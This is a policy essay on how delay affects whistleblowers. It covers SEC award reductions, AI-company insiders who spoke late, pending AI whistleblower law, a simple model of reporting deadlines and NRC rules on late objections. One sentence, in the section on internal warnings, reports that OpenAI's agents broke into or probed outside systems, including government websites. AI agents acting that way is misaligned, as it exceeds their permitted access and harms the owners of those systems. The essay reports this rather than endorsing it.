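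By the time the SEC reduces an award for delay, it has already investigated the tip and punished the company, so the reduction penalizes the insider. Nothing in its award orders suggests that investigators believed late tips less, but this is weak evidence because the SEC pays only for tips that led to successful enforcement. Outsiders would probably never hear of a late tip that staff distrusted and dropped.

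### What makes a delay unreasonable

Rule 21F-6, which eCFR's *Criteria for determining amount of award* reproduces in its current form, lists four factors that can raise an award and three that can lower it. Unreasonable delay is one of the three, alongside the whistleblower's own part in the wrongdoing and interference with a company's internal compliance system. In judging delay, the SEC may consider, among other things:

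- whether the whistleblower knew the relevant facts but failed to take reasonable steps to report the violations, or to stop them from happening or continuing;
- whether they knew the facts but reported only after learning of a related inquiry, investigation or enforcement action;
- whether they had a legitimate reason to wait.

The rule does not say how many days count as an "unreasonable delay". The SEC (2018) proposed guidance on the term when it proposed changes to the programme, but the summary of the final version in the SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) does not mention that guidance. SEC staff have given some further guidance, which National Law Review summarises. Staff look more closely at a delay if the violations continued, if investors were losing money, or if the whistleblower might profit because the sanctions had grown. They accept delays for a reasonable period of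 internal reporting, an illness or family problem, or reasonable time spent establishing the facts or finding a lawyer in order to stay anonymous.

The Commission has measured delay from different starting points, although awareness of "the relevant facts" sounds like firm knowledge. In an *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2021), it counted a delay of about 33 months from when the claimant first believed that violations were occurring. In a December 2020 case, it counted from when the claimant "unambiguously knew" of the fraud. The delay for the engineer with the medicines assistant would be eight months if counted from first suspicion and two months if counted from firm knowledge.

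### The 30% presumption

Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if that would be $5 million or less. This covers cases in which the SEC expects to collect up to about $16.7 million. The presumption holds only if none of the three negative factors applies to the whistleblower, and the SEC can still refuse the maximum if the help was limited or if paying it would not serve the public interest.

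A finding of unreasonable delay removes the presumption. The SEC can overlook the delay if the whistleblower shows that doing so would serve investors and the programme. When it adopted the rule, however, it expected that this power would "not be routinely used" (quoted by Zuckerman Law). In the 33-month case, staff considered a waiver but decided against it, partly because investors had suffered during the delay. The claimant received about $40,000.

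In smaller cases, delay now matters more than its place in a list of seven factors suggests. An insider whose wait was just short enough to be reasonable can normally count on 30%. If she waits slightly longer, her award could be anywhere between 10% and 30%, depending on how the SEC weighs the other factors. When several whistleblowers share a smaller case and at least one meets the conditions for the presumption, the SEC divides the full 30% among them and considers delay in setting each share, so money a late insider loses can go to a prompt one.

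### Reporting inside the company first

When the SEC (2011) wrote the original rules, it declined to make employees report internally before coming to the agency. Instead, it tried to encourage internal reporting by allowing a larger award for employees who use their company's compliance system. If an employee reports inside the company and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as having arrived on the day she told the company. If the company passes her report on, she can earn credit for that too, under a provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

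Missing the 120-day deadline does not disqualify her, but she loses the earlier date, and another whistleblower may have reported before her. The deadline also does not determine whether her delay was reasonable. Constantine Cannon's *And Yet Another Round of SEC Whistleblower Awards* (2026), written by lawyers who represent whistleblowers, reports that the SEC typically cuts awards for delays of more than a year, because it wants people to report to their company first.

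Reporting internally first has protected some late claimants from a cut, but not all. National Law Review's *SEC Awards Whistleblower $1.25 Million, Lowers Award Due to Unreasonable Delay* (2022) describes someone who raised the matter internally, waited about another year and a half before going to the SEC, and lost the presumption. In April 2020, the SEC made no cut for delay where a claimant had "repeatedly and tenaciously" objected inside the organisation. The D&O Diary's *Tenacious SEC Whistleblower Awarded More Than $27 Million* (2020) reports that the Commission raised that award above what its staff had recommended, to over $27 million. Persistence probably explains the difference. An employee who files one internal report and then does nothing more for eighteen months knows for most of that time that the company has not fixed the problem.

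For compliance officers, by contrast, waiting can make an award possible. They normally cannot claim one, but an exception applies once 120 days have passed since they alerted senior people at the company. Another exception lets them go straight to the SEC to prevent serious financial harm. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026) describes a chief compliance officer who did this promptly during an investment scheme and was awarded the full 30% in June, although the SEC had not yet collected any money to pay it.

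### Excuses the Commission has heard

| Decision | Length of delay | Reason offered | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Blacked out; partly before the programme existed | Doubted that the SEC would act | $30–35 million |
| November 2015 | "Limited" | Risk to career; hurried tips are poor tips | Over $325,000 |
| September 2018 | More than a year | None made public | Over $1.5 million |
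| December 2020 | About two years | Staying anonymous; a plan to protect investors | Over $500,000 |
| October 2021 | Several years | None reported | About $8 million |
| 8 July 2026 | At least 27 months | None made public | About $3.5 million |

The claimant in the 2014 case lived abroad and delayed reporting because the SEC might ignore the tip. In its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2014), the Commission replied that nobody can be certain how an agency will respond, and that the claimant could have gone to other American authorities. However, it made the cut smaller because part of the delay came before Congress created the award programme.

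A former investment firm employee got no such allowance in *In the Matter of the Claim for Award* (2015). The wait was short, but the employee had told nobody about the fraud until after leaving the firm. The Commission answered the argument about risk by noting that the programme now let people report anonymously through a lawyer, as this claimant had. It answered the argument about hurried tips by saying that whistleblowers can add to a first report later. SB 53 gives developers a similar option. The Commission also said this claimant had not needed extra time to understand what was happening. It did count in the claimant's favour that they had seen only one violation and did not know how far the fraud went. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that this was the first time SEC officials had said an award could have been higher "had this whistleblower not hesitated".

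The SEC may give little weight to a plausible excuse for delay. According to its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2020), the claimant who waited two years had pursued another plan, redacted in the order, that they believed would protect all the investors and keep them anonymous. They had also approached another agency, which they said seemed uninterested and could not guarantee anonymity. When that agency called back about a month later, the claimant did not cooperate. They also reported falling ill from the stress. The Commission did not accept these reasons for the delay and stressed that investors were losing money throughout. However, it waived its filing requirements so that the claimant could still receive an award, after the claimant's lawyer had used the information to file a tip in the lawyer's own name without the claimant's fully informed consent.

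The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2018) contains the harshest language. The claimant waited more than a year after learning the facts and reported them only after hearing that the SEC was already investigating. The claimant had also gained financially while fully aware of the wrongdoing. The Commission "severely reduced" the award and warned that future claimants who behaved similarly might receive as little as the minimum.

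*SEC Severely Reduces Whistleblower Award for Unreasonable Filing Delay* (2018), a post on the BrokeAndBroker blog, criticized this decision. It argued that no law obliges anyone to become a whistleblower, that caution can look like delay, and that the SEC's warning amounts to "better never than late". The point about caution is fair, because an employee may need months to connect separate facts and then has to weigh lawyers' fees and the risk of being identified. But the post also assumes that the SEC would never have started an investigation without this tip, which cannot be right if the claimant reported after learning of one. The slogan is also overstated, since even someone who receives the minimum award gets more money than they would by not reporting.

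In October 2021 the SEC paid two whistleblowers in the same case about $32 million and about $8 million. National Law Review reports that the recipient of the larger award reported promptly and prompted the investigation, while the other waited several years and joined an existing investigation. Delay does not explain the whole $24 million gap, because the SEC also found that the prompt whistleblower had "contributed substantially more", according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Off to Hard Start in 2022 Fiscal Year* (2021). A month earlier, in another shared case, the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2021) cut a late claimant's share by less than usual because that person had given information to the whistleblower who reported early. This allowance is sensible because a colleague who passes evidence to someone braver has contributed to the report.

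The most recent of these decisions, the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (8 July 2026), is also the clearest example, because the Commission criticised the claimant's delay without mentioning any guilt. It praised the claimant's information, which had started an investigation into misconduct that would otherwise have been hard to detect. But the claimant had waited at least 27 months to report, including about a year after learning of the whistleblower programme and hiring a lawyer. That last year is the hardest to excuse, because a person with a lawyer can report anonymously.

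### What a cut costs on $10 million

Suppose the SEC collects $10 million in a case with one whistleblower. Her award can range from 10% to 30% of that, or $1 million to $3 million, so delay can cost her at most $2 million. If she has already waited two years, she must choose between a possible award of at least $1 million and nothing. The 10% minimum makes that choice easy financially. If the SEC could cut late awards to zero, she would have no financial reason to come forward.

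When several people qualify for awards in a case, the 10% minimum applies to their combined total. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for determining amount of award* (2014) requires that total to be between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The October 2021 pair received about $40 million between them, so the SEC must have collected at least $133 million, and the late whistleblower's $8 million was at most about 6% of that. An insider who suspects that a colleague has already reported therefore cannot rely on getting 10%.

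Paying insiders a share of the sanctions can also reward waiting, because the award grows with the fraud. An insider who reports at once and gets 30% of $4 million in sanctions receives $1.2 million. If she waits while the fraud and the sanctions triple, she receives the same $1.2 million at the 10% minimum, and more at any higher percentage.

Delay may have increased the claimant's award in the 2015 case. The Commission noted that the great majority of the profits it ordered the wrongdoers to give up came from misconduct after the claimant learned of the violation and before the claimant hired a lawyer or reported it. An award of just over $325,000 means that the SEC had collected between $1.1 million and $3.3 million. If a prompt tip had stopped the fraud early, the sanctions might never have reached $1 million, and the claimant would have earned nothing. The Commission said it did not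 want people to gain from delay, but a lower percentage only partly corrects the problem. Excluding money from the period of delay would be more exact, but Congress applied the 10% minimum to everything collected, which limits how much the SEC could leave out.

### What the redactions hide

The SEC blacks out both the award percentage and the sum it collected in nearly all these orders, so readers seldom learn how much delay reduced an award. In the order of 7 July 2026, also titled *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026), the Commission awarded about $1 million and held that delay had removed the 30% presumption. Since the award was between 10% and 30% of the sum collected, that sum must have been between $3.3 million and $10 million. The delay may therefore have cost this claimant almost nothing or as much as $2 million. The SEC blacked out almost all of its reasoning in another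 July order, *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026), which awarded over $1 million.

Keeping the award percentage secret protects whistleblowers, because anyone who knew it could work out the sum collected and perhaps identify the case. But it also weakens the incentive to report quickly, since an insider considering another six months of silence cannot estimate how much the delay would reduce the award. The SEC could publish the typical cut for delays of one, two and three years across all its cases without exposing anyone.

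The effect of delay is even harder to isolate when the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing. In September 2021 the SEC rewarded someone who had participated in the scheme and waited over five years to report it. Constantine Cannon (2021) puts the award at $36 million and Willkie (2021) at $26 million, and neither firm separates the cut for delay from the cut for taking part. The 2018 decision has the same problem, so its "severely reduced" award is weak evidence of what a blameless insider who reports late should expect.

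The way the Commission sets award amounts may also be unfair to claimants. In both July orders in which delay was the central issue, the commissioners changed the amount their staff had recommended without revealing whether they had raised or lowered it. Constantine Cannon points out that whistleblowers can contest an award only at the preliminary stage, before they know the commissioners will change it. A claimant who accepts the staff's figure may therefore have no chance to object to a lower one. The firm earns its fees from such claimants, but its complaint is reasonable, and the Commission could address it by allowing a short reply whenever the commissioners plan to pay less than the staff recommended.

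### What staff at AI companies could report

Staff at AI companies can use the programme, but only to report violations of the federal securities laws. The company does not have to be publicly listed, because securities fraud law also covers shares sold privately. If the engineer's company had told investors that its medicines assistant passed every dosage test while managers knew it confused milligrams with micrograms, her report could support a fraud case. If the company had not misled investors, the same fault would still endanger patients, but the SEC would have no reason to pay her for reporting it.

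The $1 million threshold for sanctions narrows the programme further. If an engineer's early warning leads the company to correct its claims before anyone invests, she has probably prevented the sanctions on which her award would depend. A share of the penalties is therefore an awkward way to reward speed in reporting AI hazards, where the most useful report arrives before the harm.

It is also easier to tell when a fraud took place. A company makes a false statement on a particular day, and every later sale to an investor has a date. An engineer, by contrast, may look at strange test results for months without knowing whether they point to a danger or a bad file. The SEC allows whistleblowers a reasonable but limited time to establish the facts. Whistleblower Network News' *Important Insights from the Past Month of SEC Whistleblower Award Orders* describes a $1.7 million award that the agency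 reduced because the whistleblower had waited about three years, even though it acknowledged their efforts to document the wrongdoing. An agency that applied Rule 21F-6 to AI hazards would have to decide how many failed tests amount to knowledge, and engineers would disagree about that in good faith.

In 2015 the SEC justified its stricter treatment of delay by arguing that insiders now had rewards, confidentiality and legal protection, and so had less excuse for waiting. An employee who reports a dangerous AI model gets none of these from the SEC if no investor was misled. By the SEC's own reasoning, her delay should be treated as leniently as delays before 2010.

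## AI company insiders: why they speak late, and whether a deadline would silence them

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was leaving OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The SEC's whistleblower awards would not have helped him, because he wanted to warn the public about the technology and had no investor fraud to report.

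A paid promise to stay silent can delay an objection that would otherwise have been prompt. Suppose an employee signs because she needs the money, then changes her mind and speaks two years later. OpenAI could hardly fault her for waiting, since it had paid for her silence. A fair rule on unexplained delay would count those two years against the company, much as English judges consider the defendant's conduct when an injury claim is brought late.

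After the press reported on its exit agreements, OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement terms, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and said it would not cancel shares they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues credit the media coverage for this change and say the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. An employee leaving another AI company would have to rely on similar coverage of her own contract.

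Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers objected that broad secrecy terms in their contracts kept them from speaking out. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Several signers withheld their names.

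Politicians have since repeated the complaint about contracts. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, states as fact that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government, while Senator Chuck Grassley's office calls the companies' use of such agreements "alleged". The evidence consists mostly of testimony from people who did speak. It includes few people who signed and stayed silent, so the known cases probably understate the problem by an unknown amount.

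### Warnings that start inside the company

The 2024 letter asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. In return, its signers accepted that staff should try such a channel before publishing confidential information. That is reasonable, but using the channel takes time, and an outsider who counts the days from discovery to publication will mistake that time for silence.

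*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including Australian and American government websites. If the report is right, some employees objected in time. One who went to a regulator in October, after executives dismissed her warning, would appear to have objected several months late.

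Most insiders seem to raise concerns with their employer first. The SEC's annual reports have generally shown that about three quarters or more of the employees who won whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally. This figure concerns financial fraud and covers only people whose tips led to successful cases, who may have been unusually persistent. Still, when nothing else is known about an insider, it makes loyalty a more likely reason for delay than a cynical motive.

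### Fear of dismissal

Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company fired her within weeks, in January 2026. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell which account is true, and that uncertainty is enough to make the colleagues cautious. An engineer deciding whether to report a fault will hesitate if she thinks retaliation is possible, even without proof, because she has to consider how she would pay the rent if she lost her job.

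Research on corporate fraud suggests that the fear is reasonable. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the identified employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The figure relies on the employees' own accounts and leaves out anyone who reported quietly and kept their job, but it describes the cases that other employees would have heard about.

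### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". The announcement had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

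*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also said that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

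Whether the Anthropic researcher spoke late depends on when his time to object began. He had worked in the industry for three years, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that executives who choose careful words for the press "express fear privately". He had presumably heard some of these fears before September. On a strict view, his time would run from the first such conversation.

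His move between the two companies suggests a better explanation. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report relaying the Wall Street Journal, says that he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but then concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He could not have learned this about Anthropic from outside. Someone who suspects that one company is careless, and then finds the same pressure at a more careful one, has spent the time gathering evidence.

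Coxon also left the industry, so he no longer risked offending a future employer there. For many insiders, the consequences of speaking become bearable only when they resign, which may be long after they first understood the problem. In at least some cases, then, insiders speak at the end of a career because leaving freed them to, and critics are wrong to treat the timing as a sign of opportunism.

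Anthropic's leaders did not criticize Coxon's timing either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means keeping a system far more capable than people under human control and in line with human aims. paddo reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". A warning's lateness gives little reason to doubt it when the people who run the company accept most of it.

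The sharpest criticism came from the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, quoted by Willison in *347 posts tagged “ai-ethics”*. He objected that Coxon had mentioned attacks on infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without saying how either would happen. Cantrill pointed out that Coxon is not an expert in either field, and argued that people who raise an alarm must be careful because the public trusts specialists.

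That criticism is strong against the particular catastrophes Coxon named, but much weaker against his account of what colleagues say and why they keep working, which he was well placed to give. It also conflicts with any demand that insiders speak quickly, because a pretraining researcher who wanted to satisfy Cantrill would have to find a biologist, describe confidential work to them and wait for an opinion. Insiders often know one part of a system well and must guess at the rest, so critics can fault them for speaking too soon or, if they wait to fill the gaps, for speaking too late.

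### Two deadlines that are easy to confuse

Suppose the engineer with the medicines assistant had a deadline for raising concerns and had to report a fault within 30 days of noticing it. If she reports the fault and the company then fires her, her complaint about the firing has a separate deadline. If she misses that one, she can lose reinstatement and back pay, but her warning about milligrams and micrograms is still just as valid.

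The main whistleblower laws that could cover AI company staff in the United States, the European Union and Britain do not appear to set a deadline for raising a concern. They differ widely on retaliation.

| Law | Time to complain of retaliation | Deadline for raising the concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Labor Department first, apparently within 90 days; any later court action within 6 years of the retaliation and 3 years of learning the facts, and never after 10 | None |
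| US Occupational Safety and Health Act | 30 days | None |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (fraud at listed companies) | 180 days | None |
| Dodd-Frank Act (reports to the SEC) | Same 6, 3 and 10 years, but straight to court | None |
| California, SB 53 | No period of its own; probably 3 years under the state's general rule | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Left to each member state | None |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | 3 months, or 6 once a 2025 reform applies | None |

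The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to punish current or former employees and contractors who report certain AI dangers. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would give them six years to file a claim. That period may matter less than it seems to, because it applies to a lawsuit, and a worker may sue only after complaining to the Labor Department and waiting 180 days without a final decision.

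For that first complaint, the bill borrows the procedure of an aviation safety law, section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code, which allows 90 days from the retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedure but sets its own limit of 180 days. The AI bill sets no limit of its own, so an engineer fired on 1 March 2027 would probably have to complain by 30 May. If she missed that date, the remaining years would not help her.

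Under the bill, nobody may sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after they knew or should have known the relevant facts. A fired employee usually knows at once, so she would have three years. The six-year limit would matter to someone who discovers much later that a former employer had quietly blacklisted her. Read literally, the bill's ten-year maximum adds nothing, because the six-year limit would already have ended every claim. The drafters seem to have copied all three numbers from Dodd-Frank, which lets whistleblowers go directly to court.

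British employees face the hardest deadline in practice if they want a tribunal to keep their contracts alive until their whistleblowing cases are decided. They must apply within seven days of losing their jobs. A tribunal can extend the ordinary three-month limit for bringing a claim if meeting it was not reasonably practicable.

These short limits can affect safety indirectly, because a person who knows she will have only 30 days to find a lawyer if she is fired may decide not to speak. Lengthening the period for retaliation complaints would do the public very little harm, since the danger has already been reported by then and only the employment dispute is delayed.

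### How protection can itself encourage waiting

A law without a reporting deadline can still affect when people report. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, SB 53 protects disclosures about AI dangers only above its "catastrophic" threshold, and the Medicare breach fell far below it. California also limits this protection to staff whose job is to handle critical safety incidents, though anyone can use the state's general whistleblower law to report illegal acts. A cautious employee will want to take the time to make sure the danger is large enough before she relies on the statute.

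The federal bill would lower that threshold to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and an employee would need only a reasonable belief. Sayidali and colleagues praise this as its defining feature. But the bill defines an AI violation as breaking federal law or *failing to respond appropriately* to such a danger. When the engineer first tells her manager about the dosage fault, the company has had no chance to respond. A strict court could find that this warning disclosed no violation, and protect only a second warning made after the manager ignored her. Judges might well read the bill more generously, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

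The bill would also protect only reports to the employer, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, so it would not cover Coxon's posts or an open letter. That limit is defensible, since a public post can reveal secrets that a letter to a congressional committee would not, but it leaves Kokotajlo's original problem partly unsolved. A company could no longer punish a former employee for writing to a senator, but it could still try to hold him to a promise not to criticise it in the press.

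The order of steps is stricter in Europe. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, a person who goes public normally has protection only if she first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in the time allowed, usually three months. There are exceptions for imminent danger and for cases where an official report would be risky or pointless. An insider who follows this procedure may go public three months after her first report, and that delay should not count against her.

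The directive sets deadlines only for whoever receives the report. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Under SB 53, the largest developers must give monthly updates to a person who reports anonymously. These limits shorten the wait for a response without giving anyone a reason to stay silent.

### Where the federal bill stands

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action more than a year later. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. Twenty-two campaign groups wrote to the chairman of the labour committee in support of the bill.

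In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment strengthens the proposal by covering contractors, although the 2025 bill already covered them. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the 2025 bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

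There is still no federal whistleblower law specifically for staff at AI companies, and any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill as December began and that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Grassley will then lose his chairmanship, but Coons is a Democrat, so a new version would have a sponsor in the majority. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) mentions another route, a House package of more than 20 AI proposals that includes support for whistleblowers.

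### What the companies promise their staff

Company policy matters more than usual while the law has such gaps. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches and protection from retaliation. It also said it would not use non-disparagement terms in a way that discouraged people from raising safety concerns in public. The policy set no deadline for using the channel. OpenAI opened an anonymous integrity line for its employees that year.

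Under many corporate codes of conduct, employees are expected to report problems "promptly". This is harmless as encouragement, but if failure to report is also a disciplinary offence, an employee who has hesitated for two months would be confessing to misconduct by coming forward. An AI company that wants late reports should state in its policy that it will not punish anyone for the delay alone.

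Such a policy would have to distinguish hesitation from concealment. An engineer who deleted the logs during those two months did something worse than wait, and the company could discipline her for that without discouraging colleagues who merely took too long to decide from speaking up.

### An invented insider weighs her options

A simple model shows how penalties for lateness could affect whether an insider speaks. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose an insider values being heard at 100, because she cares about the users, and puts the risk to her career and friendships at 60. If the company will give her report full attention, she gains 40 by speaking.

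Now suppose she is late. Under a bar, she loses 60 by speaking and gains nothing. A 30% discount reduces the value of being heard to 70, which leaves her a gain of 10. A 50% discount leaves her a loss of 10. She stays silent if the discount exceeds 40%.

| How the company treats a late report | Result if speaking costs 60 | Result if speaking costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Full hearing | +40 | +70 |
| 30% discount | +10 | +40 |
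| 50% discount | −10 | +20 |
| Bar | −60 | −30 |

The right-hand column shows the possible effect of legal protection. If a good statute and a decent severance agreement halve what she stands to lose by speaking, she will speak even when she expects people to believe her only half as much. Under a bar on late objections, she stays silent in both columns, because no protection makes it worthwhile to send a report that nobody will open.

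In the model, her decision also depends heavily on whether she expects a prompt report to be heard. If she thinks the chance is only even, speaking on time is worth 50 to her, less than the 60 she loses by speaking, so she keeps quiet even without a deadline. To speak, she needs to put the chance above 60%, or above about 86% if her report is discounted by 30% for lateness. Employees who had watched executives brush aside warnings about model testing might reasonably have put it below 60%. A company would do more to encourage these employees to speak by starting to answer reports than by announcing a deadline.

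A real insider might speak anyway out of duty, or stay silent out of embarrassment. Insiders also have different amounts to lose. If a timely objection is worth 100 to the person making it, a senior researcher with savings and job offers may lose 20 by speaking, while a junior colleague whose visa depends on her employer may lose 80. The junior colleague would still gain 20 by speaking on time, but if lateness cut the objection's value by 30%, she would lose 10 and so stay silent. A penalty for lateness is therefore most likely to silence the people who already had the most reason to hesitate.

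### Ten insiders and a deadline

A deadline's effect on a whole company depends on how many people would speak sooner to meet it. Suppose ten insiders each know of a different fault, and four are ready to speak before a proposed deadline while six would be ready only after it. Without the deadline, all ten report.

Then the company announces that it will not examine late reports. Two of the six meet the deadline, and the other four say nothing. The company receives six reports instead of ten, all of them early.

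At this company, the deadline turns two late reports into early ones and prevents four others. If an early report is worth *E* to the public and a late one is worth *L*, the total is 4*E* + 6*L* without the deadline and 6*E* with it. The deadline is worthwhile only if 2*E* is greater than 6*L*, so an early report must be worth more than three times as much as a late one.

That threshold falls as more of the six hurry. If three did, an early report would have to be worth more than twice as much as a late one, and if four did, more than one and a half times as much. Haste could also raise the threshold. If the two hurried reports were only three quarters as useful as the others because their writers had less time to check them, being early would have to make a report worth more than four times as much.

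Some AI hazards might meet such a test. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, so a warning the day before could be far more useful than one the day after. Personal data already used in training is a weaker example, since Meta could leave it out of later training. For most faults in a system the company still runs, the comparison favors having no deadline. The engineer's report in month nine came too late for one patient but could still protect everyone who asked about a dose in month ten.

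Under these assumptions, a 30% discount would work better than the bar. All six late insiders would still gain 10 by speaking, and each would have gained 40 by being ready sooner, so they would have some reason to hurry and no reason to give up. But nobody can fix a discount so precisely. A manager who usually discounts late reports by 30% may discount them by 60% after a bad week, and employees will decide whether to speak based on the discount they fear.

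### What researchers have measured

No one seems to have studied how many employees speak, hurry or stay silent when they are given a deadline for raising a safety concern. So the guess that two of six would hurry isn't based on data, and the claim that deadlines silence people is only a plausible inference.

The evidence on rewards is better. Dyck and his co-authors compared health care with other industries. Because the US government pays many health care bills, employees who expose fraud there can often claim a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% elsewhere. This was not an experiment, and health care may differ in other ways, such as how easily a nurse or a billing clerk can recognise a false claim. Still, the gap is large enough to make it hard to believe that money had no effect. The study measured who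 exposed the fraud, so it does not show whether rewards make people report sooner.

The SEC could help fill that gap. It has years of tips from people who knew that delay might reduce their awards, and it could compare how long insiders waited to report before and after it began explaining why it cut awards. Nobody else can make that comparison because of the SEC's redactions. Britain may provide a test of the other kind of deadline, the time limit on retaliation complaints, when the limit for tribunal claims doubles. If more people reported dangers after the change, that would suggest the short limit had been keeping some of them quiet.

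Research on ordinary procrastination supports deadlines. In *Choice Under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students $5 to complete and return a long questionnaire. Of those given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline. Fewer students returned it when they had more time, probably because they could always start on another day.

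### The case for a date

Something similar to that experiment happens in offices. An engineer who has decided in principle to report a fault may wait for one more test, for her manager to return from holiday, or for a colleague to go first. Each reason is sensible at the time, but together they can delay the report by a year. With a deadline, she has to decide. She can also tell her colleagues "The policy required me to report it by Friday", which sounds less like an accusation than "I decided to report you" and may make it easier to speak up.

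A shared deadline could also help when several people know about the same problem and each is waiting for another to speak. Open letters work partly because nobody has to go first. On 28 July 2026, as Willison recounts, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. This letter was easy to sign, though, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it too.

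Returning a questionnaire carried no risk, however, and a student who missed the deadline lost $5. The insiders who wait longest are often afraid of being penalized for speaking, and a deadline adds a second penalty for speaking late. A deadline works best on people who are merely procrastinating, but a company rarely knows whether an employee is procrastinating or afraid.

A company can get much of the benefit of a deadline without barring late objections. Before each release, and every few months while the system is in use, it could ask everyone who worked on the system whether they have an unresolved safety concern, and set a date for replies. Anyone who missed the date could still report the next week and receive a full hearing. In the example of the ten insiders, two of the six who would otherwise report late would hurry to meet the date, and the other four would still report late. The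 company would therefore receive all ten reports, six of them early.

The form should accept "I have no concerns at present" as an answer and state underneath that the employee may change it at any time. If the form required staff to certify that the system was safe, the company could later use the signature to discredit anyone who changed her mind, and a nervous employee would foresee this.

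## Late safety objections to licensed nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, has long had written rules for late safety objections. It rejects most of them but makes an exception if the danger is grave enough. This exception was in force by 2008, when it appeared in the NRC's *Motions to reopen*.

How much lateness matters depends on where the objector raises the problem.

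| Route | Time limit | What a late objector must show |
|---|---|---|
| Objection in a licensing hearing | Usually 60 days from the public notice | New and materially different information, raised promptly |
| Motion to reopen a closed record | Must be "timely" | An exceptionally grave issue, on top of the usual conditions |
| Petition against an existing licence | None | Nothing extra |

### Sixty days to object

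When a company applies for a licence, the NRC publishes a notice, and people whose interests the licence may affect can ask for a hearing. They submit "contentions", or specific disputes about the application, to an independent licensing board with legal and technical expertise. The NRC's March 2026 proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, gives the standard time limit for contentions as 60 days from the notice, or 20 days for a licence transfer.

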